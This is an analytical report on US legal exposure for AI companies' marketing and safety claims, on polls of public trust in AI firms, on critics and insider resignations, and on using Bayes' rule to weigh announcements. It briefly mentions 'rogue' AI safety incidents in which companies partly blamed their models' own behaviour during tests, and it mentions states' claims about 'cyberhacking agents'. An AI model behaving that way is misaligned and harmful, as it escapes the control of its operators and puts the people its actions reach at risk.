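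The FTC generally does not pursue honest opinions or obvious boasts, which lawyers call puffery. Anthropic's "near-human levels of comprehension" and Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era" probably fall into this category. A boast is riskier when it appears alongside specific claims and makes them more believable. In a 1978 case, the FTC decided that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was not mere puffery, because the seller had also grossly exaggerated what the antenna could do.

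A company can break the law with a claim that turns out to be true. The FTC (1984) requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. How much evidence they need depends on factors like the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that writes "tests prove" must already have those tests. Later evidence doesn't undo the violation, though the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true.

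In April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of zero-days. Legally, the evidence Anthropic had at the time would matter more than the confirmations that came in May. That evidence was mainly an extrapolation from a sample of reviewed reports, which was probably a reasonable basis for the claim when it was made.

Competitors can sue as well. The Lanham Act, another federal law, lets a business sue a rival whose false advertising harms it.

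### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The FTC has already compared an advertised AI accuracy score with a measured one. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. But it was using a free model that students in Norway had built for an undergraduate thesis and trained only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

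The 98.3% figure came from the students' tests on academic text. Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other ordinary prose, and hadn't tested it on either. The students had also published results for non-academic text, where their model's best accuracy was 74.5% and it recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC then made a mismatched comparison too. Its press release set Workado's 98% against 53% and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 98.3% is the share of all texts that the model classified correctly, while 53.2% covers only the texts written by AI. The comparable score for all texts is 74.5%. If the 53.2% and 74.5% scores come from the same test and people wrote half of its texts, the model must have recognised about 96% of the human texts, since 53.2 and 95.8 average 74.5. A coin toss would get half of them right. Workado's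 claim was still about 24 percentage points too high.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* of 21 August 2025 settled the case. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and the order included no fine. It bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, including records of how it avoided overlap between training and test data and why the test data suit the product's expected uses. Each violation of the order can cost Workado up to $53,088.

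Outsiders may never see those records. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) described a requirement that Workado post a statement of the evidence on its website. The final order omits that requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to it.

The case against Workado was easy to make because the company had no evidence that its product worked for the use it advertised, and published tests contradicted its claim. A frontier AI company that ran a benchmark properly and disclosed its settings in a footnote would be much harder to sue. The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing.

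### The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now investigating two much larger companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer of 2026. On 14 October, the agency sent each company a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

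On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Curi also reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands, but didn't name the companies.

The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies told customers about safety with what their staff knew. But by late October, it had neither said publicly which statements it was examining nor charged either company. An investigation can end without a case. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

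The public doesn't usually know this much about an investigation. In 1984 the FTC wrote that it would rarely reveal investigations of advertisers' evidence before they were complete. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has ordered AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. Anthropic had warned investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi wrote that the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. But the demand is weak evidence of unequal treatment, because OpenAI received a similar demand for documents and people at other companies must testify too.

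Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that at least eight states are suing OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws. Among other things, they accuse it of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The states still have to prove their allegations, and "adequate" is hard to define. A court would first have to decide what reasonable users took OpenAI's assurances to mean.

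### What companies tell investors

Securities law covers false claims that could affect people who buy or sell a company's shares. The main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5, prohibits misleading statements about facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors who sue under it must show that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The rule can apply to a launch post that is likely to influence investors, and it covers private companies as well as listed ones.

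In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, a formerly Nasdaq-listed company that sold restaurants an AI system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders needed human help, and that Presto hadn't disclosed that its early units ran on another company's technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings and paid no fine. The SEC didn't have to prove intent, because one of the provisions it used also covers careless misstatements.

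A company takes a bigger risk with its prospectus, the document that describes the company and its shares to investors in a public offering. If the prospectus contains an important false statement, people who bought the shares can sue the company even if it made an honest mistake. Directors and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they took reasonable care to check. The law gives companies some protection for forecasts, but not for those made in an initial public offering.

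In a June essay, Anthropic wrote that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code as in 2024. If Anthropic had miscounted, investors suing over the essay would have to show that it knew about the mistake or was reckless. If the same number had appeared in a prospectus, they would mainly have to show that it was false and important.

In a 2015 case involving the company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in a prospectus can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. A statement that AGI has arrived would therefore carry more legal risk in a prospectus than at a press briefing.

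These differences already matter because Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors by 26 October, and OpenAI had filed for a public offering in June, as Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. When a company's launch posts make stronger claims than its prospectus, the prospectus probably better reflects what the company thinks it can prove.

### New rules for frontier AI companies

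California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It bars frontier AI companies from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or misleading people about how they manage that risk. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the law also bars large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A developer is large if its annual revenue is above $500 million.

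The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the definition covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of several things the law lists, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The harms to individual ChatGPT users in the states' lawsuits are therefore outside this rule.

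Before the bill passed, lawmakers also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The largest AI companies would lose far more money from bad publicity than from the fine.

Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk would be hard to challenge under SB 53. METR agreed with the rating, though it found the supporting case inadequate, and Anthropic had listed weaknesses in its own argument, which is evidence of good faith. A statement about what a company does is easier to test. If a company announced that its bioweapon filters covered every use of its models but had switched them off for some, its logs would prove the statement false.

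Some people worry that such a ban gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish their assessments of that risk, including any role outside evaluators played, in a system card or elsewhere. Executives may still become more guarded in interviews.

Other measures add reporting duties and audits. The details in the table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

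| Measure | Dates | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation. |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers must have annual independent audits from 2028. |
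| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (voluntary) | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. |

Illinois may do the most to improve the evidence behind companies' safety claims. California requires companies to disclose the role of any outside evaluators but doesn't require them to use any. The White House Accord brings in auditors sooner, but the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are due to hire them a month before the minimum standards are ready. The accord could still have some legal force, because the FTC could treat it as deceptive if a company falsely told customers that it was keeping its commitments.

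### Which launch claims the law reaches

Benchmark scores are the easiest launch claims to challenge, because they are specific factual statements that companies publish to attract customers. But Epoch AI found that large exaggerations were rare, and the law is less clear on misleading comparisons between accurate scores. Meta's rating for Llama 4 Maverick would probably make a stronger case than Gemini's or Astra's scores, because it was for a version developers couldn't download. Meta disclosed this in fine print, so a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

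Kevin Weil's claim that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems was false and easy to check. A legal case over it seems unlikely, though, because he deleted the post and few people choose a chatbot for its record on Erdős problems. Consumer law is even less likely to apply to the dispute over credit for OpenAI's later proofs, because the people with a grievance were mathematicians rather than customers.

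Anthropic's count of merged code is a claim about its own engineers. If the company used it to suggest that customers would speed up as much, it would need evidence for that claim too. Testimonials from satisfied programmers shouldn't be enough, because the developers in METR's first trial judged their own speed badly.

More of these rules apply to safety claims than to any other kind, but they work best against specific statements about tests, incidents and safeguards. Without agreed standards for safety evidence, a company can easily call a risk low and defend that as a reasonable opinion.

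The biggest gap concerns what companies leave out. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, even when the missing information would help customers. A company can publish only the benchmarks on which its model did well, as Lawrence Chan suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-4o, if it doesn't suggest that the selection is complete or typical. It can also announce a proof without saying how many attempts failed. Similarly, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that silence alone doesn't violate Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements. A prospectus has to disclose more, including the main risks to investors, but no rule specifically requires it to include a model's bad benchmark results.

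## How far the public and specialists trust AI companies

Courts and regulators will never rule on most of the claims in launch posts, so people have to decide for themselves how much to believe. In polls from late 2025 and 2026, most Americans expressed little trust in AI companies. But the results depend heavily on what the pollsters asked, because a person can dislike AI and still admire one of the companies that make it, or think a company is greedy and still believe its benchmark scores.

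### Trust in AI and trust in the companies

More American voters viewed AI itself negatively than positively. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters from 27 February to 3 March, 46% viewed AI negatively and 26% positively (Fortune, 2026). Of the subjects in the poll, only Iran and the Democratic Party had worse ratings. In the same poll, 57% thought AI's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and 34% thought the opposite (The Washington Times, 2026).

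How pessimistic people seem depends partly on whether they can choose a middle answer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 39% said AI does more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts of both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) covers 1,320 people questioned in June and July about AI's effect on the US over the next ten years. Of these, 39% expected a negative effect, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, offered no middle answer to a question about AI's effect on people's daily lives, and 53% expected more harm than good.

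Pollsters also asked about trust, but not always in the same thing. YouGov (2026), polling for The Economist in February, asked how much people trust AI itself. Gallup asked whether they trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which includes banks that use chatbots as well as AI companies such as OpenAI. Quinnipiac asked about trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic (2026) used YouGov's panel to ask whether people trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. Verasight, in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), asked whether people trust the US government or Anthropic more "to determine whether the model is safe".

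| What people judged | Poll | Sample | Share expressing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI itself | YouGov, 13–16 February 2026 | US adults | 35% |
| Businesses' use of AI | Gallup, 2026 | US adults | 27% |
| Leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | 24% |
| AI companies' decisions about AI | Anthropic, 1 November–11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | 15% |
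| Anthropic's judgement of a model's safety, compared with the government's | Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 US adults | 14% |

In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies with decisions about AI, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government and 43% who trusted independent experts. The remaining 85% includes people who skipped the question or answered "don't know", so not all of them necessarily distrust AI companies. Anthropic's post about the results doesn't give the question's exact wording. Americans seem reluctant to trust most institutions with AI, though AI companies came last. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that only 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%.

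Anthropic had some stake in the results, since it used them to promote its proposals for mandatory outside testing. Quinnipiac had no such proposals to promote and also found very little trust. In its poll, 45% of respondents had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, and another 29% answered "not so much".

The share who chose Anthropic in Verasight's poll, 14%, is low partly because 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Of those who chose, about a third chose Anthropic.

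Young adults seem to distinguish between trusting AI and trusting the businesses that use it. YouGov found that they were more likely than older adults to trust AI. But among Gallup's respondents aged 18 to 29, only 20% trusted businesses to use it responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier, and 41% had no trust in them at all.

Many people also doubt the companies' motives. When Verasight asked why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry, 43% of respondents said mainly to help themselves and block competitors, while 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% said both motives mattered equally, and a third weren't sure.

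People who doubt a company's motives may still believe what it says about its technology. Quinnipiac found that 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, a danger that AI executives have publicised. But the public doesn't always accept the industry's forecasts. In a study described in the AI Index, the public and experts agreed in only 9% of cases when predicting specific AI abilities. When they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time.

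### The reputations of Anthropic and OpenAI

Opinions of individual companies differ much more than these averages suggest. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports the 2026 results of the Axios Harris Poll 100, which ranks the reputations of the companies most visible to Americans. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's partisan gap was 1 point.

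In the Harris Poll (2026), 18,523 people rated companies between 13 February and 3 March. Each person rated two companies they knew at least somewhat, so only about 325 people rated each company. If about 130 of them supported each party, and individual scores typically varied by 20 points, the standard error of a partisan gap would be about 2.5 points. OpenAI's 11-point change is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic's gap is less certain and could easily be several points in either direction.

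Many Americans couldn't have rated Anthropic because they hadn't heard of it. For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies on a list they had heard of. They found that 74% had heard of OpenAI, 47% of Anthropic and 15% of xAI, while at least 92% had heard of each of the older technology giants, such as Google and Amazon. Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented, which means that few people were ticking names at random.

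The products are better known. In Verasight's June poll, 90% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT, 51% of Claude and 51% of Grok, though the poll named Elon Musk beside Grok, which probably raised its figure.

Anthropic's high rank in the Harris poll reflects the opinions of people who already knew the company. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to have heard of it. Harris weights each company's raters to match the adult population, but weighting can't show what people who had never heard of Anthropic would think of it.

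Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, fared much worse in an August survey by CNBC and Generation Lab. More than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 didn't trust him to act responsibly with AI, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026). About 70% distrusted Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 15th place, because the survey covered only young people, asked about a person rather than a company, and took place half a year later. Neither result is a good summary of what Americans in general think of Anthropic.

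For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered open questions aloud between 23 March and 3 April, a format that let them admit how little they knew. Most had little to say about particular AI companies because they didn't know enough to tell them apart. Those with opinions mostly talked about ethical conduct, privacy and whether a company put profit before the public good. Several praised Anthropic for its limits on military and surveillance uses, while Palantir and xAI drew the most criticism.

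### The reasons people give

Job loss from AI was the most common worry in Anthropic's survey, at 64%, while 56% worried about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

Privacy comes close behind, or ahead in some polls. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reports that 63% of voters in an April Fox News poll thought AI hurts privacy and 13% thought it helps. For job creation, 56% thought it hurts and 21% thought it helps. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reports that 64% held that view in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC.

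Most of these results come from questions with fixed answers, so people could choose only from the options the pollster had thought of. Slingshot's open question about AI in general is a useful check, and the most common worries there were a lack of regulation, job losses and misinformation. But Slingshot also asked some leading questions. In one, it told people that an AI executive had said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, then asked how this made them feel. Nearly half (48%) expressed fear or firm opposition, but they were reacting to a frightening forecast, so the figure doesn't show what people worry about unprompted.

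The public strongly supports outside checks. In Verasight's poll, 89% wanted companies to publish safety test results, and the same share wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release. Verasight didn't mention any drawbacks in those questions, but Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slow development. The priority people give to outside checks is less clear. When Anthropic asked people to choose three ways to make AI benefit humanity, 29% included independent watchdogs, well below the 47% who chose legal liability for harm.

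### Do exaggerated claims cause the distrust?

The polls offer only thin evidence that exaggerated announcements have damaged the public's trust in AI companies. The main reasons people give for distrust concern what AI may do to them, not inflated benchmark scores. A disputed launch post from Anthropic is also unlikely to cause distrust among people who have never heard of the company.

The timing of the disputes also doesn't fit well with a large loss of public trust. Gallup found that trust in businesses' use of AI rose gradually from 2023 to 2025, during the disputes over Gemini Ultra, o3 and Llama 4, and was still higher in 2026 than in 2023 or 2024. Quinnipiac's results on whether AI does more harm than good barely changed between March and September 2026, despite the disputes over Mythos and mathematical credit in those months. Both questions are broad, so they could miss a loss of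 trust in one company, but they should have shown a large effect on general opinion.

Exaggerated claims also don't easily explain the partisan gap in views of OpenAI, because Democrats and Republicans heard the same announcements. Axios suggests that President Trump's support for AI may have reassured Republicans, while Democrats have become more sceptical of the industry. Politics is a more likely explanation than benchmark scores, though the poll can't prove it.

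Exaggeration could still do harm when people believe it. Axios reports that AI executives' predictions of job losses are adding to Americans' fears. If those predictions prove too high, the companies will have frightened people with false claims without being caught in a lie. Exaggeration may also reduce public trust slowly, as journalists and specialists lose trust first and pass on their doubts.

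People who use AI a lot trust AI companies more, but this doesn't show how companies gain trust. About 6% of Anthropic's respondents used AI every day for both work and personal life. They trusted every institution in the survey, including AI companies, more than other respondents did. Using AI may have reassured them, or trusting people may be more willing to use it. These daily users were no less likely to want oversight, with 74% wanting the government involved, compared with 71% of all respondents.

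Pollsters could test the effect of exaggeration directly by showing one randomly chosen group a company's claim, another the claim with a later correction, and a third neither, then asking all three how far they trust the company. Verasight's June poll, which took only two days, used this method for a different purpose. It described a bill that would move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund, and told half of its respondents that the sponsor was Senator Bernie Sanders. Support was 64% in that group and 69% among those who read only that "a Senator" had proposed it, a difference about as large as chance could produce. A similar test with a launch post and its correction would provide much better evidence than comparing trends.

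### The case for discounting company claims

Specialists are much more optimistic about AI than the public, but this doesn't mean they trust AI companies more, since they could expect AI to be useful and still doubt the companies' announcements. The AI Index cites surveys that Pew Research Center ran in 2024, in which 73% of 1,013 AI experts expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The experts had presented or published at AI conferences.

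Some well-known critics recommend doubting AI companies' claims as a rule. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, argues that readers should "almost entirely discount any claims made by the AI companies themselves" until outsiders can verify them. He notes that Anthropic had already credited an older model, Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 zero-days, so finding flaws was not a new ability. He considers Mythos's score of 83.1% on one cybersecurity benchmark, up from 66.6% for Opus 4.6, solid but incremental progress. That understates the change, because the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half.

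Newport's own evidence shows how hard his rule is to apply consistently. He cited the head of Hugging Face and Stanislav Fort of AISLE as separate sources for the claim that cheap models could find the same flaws. A reader commented that both were describing the same experiment. AISLE also had a product to sell, so Newport should have treated its results with as much caution as Anthropic's.

In *「超知能」近づく？*, the Japanese edition of a September column for MIT Technology Review, Gebru and Bender (2026) write that experts who looked into the summer's hacking incidents found poor security, and that the mathematical results were less original than they first seemed. In their view, terms like "superintelligence" and "rogue model" make products sound powerful and shift responsibility from companies to software. They want policymakers and the public to rely on independent experts instead.

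They are right about responsibility, since people at the companies chose how to set up the tests that went wrong. But poor security does not fully explain the failures, as Anthropic acknowledged when it also blamed its models' behaviour.

A third position separates current products from promises about the future. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, writes that AI "isn't vaporware" but that "the A.I. future" is. He complains that the industry uses one word for spam filters, frontier models and things that don't exist yet, so the success of ordinary software makes speculative claims easier to believe. The distinction is useful, but what counted as current changed quickly in 2026. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on the day Karpf's essay appeared, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

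Those proofs are the best evidence against the critics. Anyone who dismissed all mathematical announcements after the dispute over OpenAI's August results would have been wrong about two of the most important results of the year. Dismissing Mythos as advertising would have meant missing more than a thousand confirmed serious software flaws.

Newport's rule partly allows for this, since he would discount a claim only until outsiders have checked it. The harm in waiting depends on how long the check takes. Independent mathematicians confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, so waiting for them did almost no harm. Anthropic took about six weeks to publish outside reviewers' results for the flaws Mythos had found. A customer choosing a chatbot could easily wait that long, but a team responsible for a hospital's software might have been better off preparing at once. Outsiders will never check a claim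 like "Welcome to the AGI era", so it is sensible to ignore it.

Critics also point to the companies' financial motives. *Against credulous AI hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that Anthropic published claims about an unreleased model in order to build excitement before selling shares to the public. The motive is real, but Anthropic would have it even if the claims were true, so how its similar claims have turned out is a better guide to whether these are true.

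### What insiders say

Two resignations in autumn 2026 drew attention to the views of AI company employees, who know things that outside critics can't. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September. Gebru and Bender quote his accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI are racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's fate. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a post on LessWrong, says people had already begun to admit they feared AI might kill everyone, and that Coxon's resignation turned this into "an avalanche".

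The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He judged current models to be low-risk, which matches Anthropic's official rating. His estimate shows that serious worry about the future was not limited to people who had left.

By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Outsiders can partly check that reply by seeing when the company pauses its work and what it changes. They can't check Robinson's description of the culture as easily, although he was well placed to observe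 it. His criticism deserves attention because outsiders rely on the reports he worked on, but a bad culture doesn't by itself mean any report was false.

Coxon's testimony is strongest on what the companies are doing and how their staff talk about it. Working at Anthropic gives someone only a limited advantage in forecasting whether superintelligence would kill people. Two resignations also can't show how common such views are among staff, because satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying. An anonymous staff survey would be more informative.

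Some critics think such warnings serve the industry. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are also presenting their work as supremely important and worthy of enormous investment. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. This criticism is plausible for executives who keep building the technology they warn about, a contradiction that several of Slingshot's respondents noticed in Elon Musk. It applies less well to Coxon, who quit and accused a former employer of recklessness.

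### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much an announcement should change someone's mind. As an invented example, suppose a reader gives a company's claim a 50% chance of being true, and the company would announce it 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. After the announcement, the chance that the claim is true is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 75%.

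If the company would announce the claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, the same formula gives 50%, so the reader should keep the belief they started with. People make a mistake when they treat such a boast as evidence that the product doesn't work. The same reasoning applies to Jacobin's argument. If executives would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, their warnings are evidence of neither danger nor safety.

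Now suppose an outsider checks the claim with a test that confirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones.

| How often the company announces such claims | Belief after the announcement | If the check confirms it | If the check doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% if true, 30% if false | 75% | 96% | 25% |
| 90% either way | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The outside check changes belief substantially in both rows, even when the announcement provided no evidence, because the check's result depends on whether the claim is true, not on what the company wants to say. A check that shares the company's errors is much less useful. If an outsider reruns a faulty benchmark, the test might confirm 80% of false claims, and a positive result would then raise belief only from 75% to 77%.

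Counting one check twice causes the opposite problem. In the table's first row, a single failed check lowers belief from 75% to 25%. A reader who mistook two reports of that check for independent tests, as Newport did with the AISLE experiment, would lower it to less than 4%.

How much to discount an announcement also depends on the kind of claim. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that companies rarely publish greatly inflated scores on well-known benchmarks. If a company would announce a false score only 5% of the time, its announcement should raise belief in the score from 50% to 95%, and an outside check would add little. A claim that AGI has arrived is closer to the second row of the table, because a company can define AGI to suit its latest model.

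Readers can apply the same reasoning to what a company leaves out. Suppose a company would announce a good result on a standard benchmark 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and a reader initially thinks the two results are equally likely. If the company announces nothing, the chance that the result was good falls from 50% to 12.5%. Lawrence Chan therefore had reason to be suspicious when OpenAI's post on GPT-4o left out four benchmarks.
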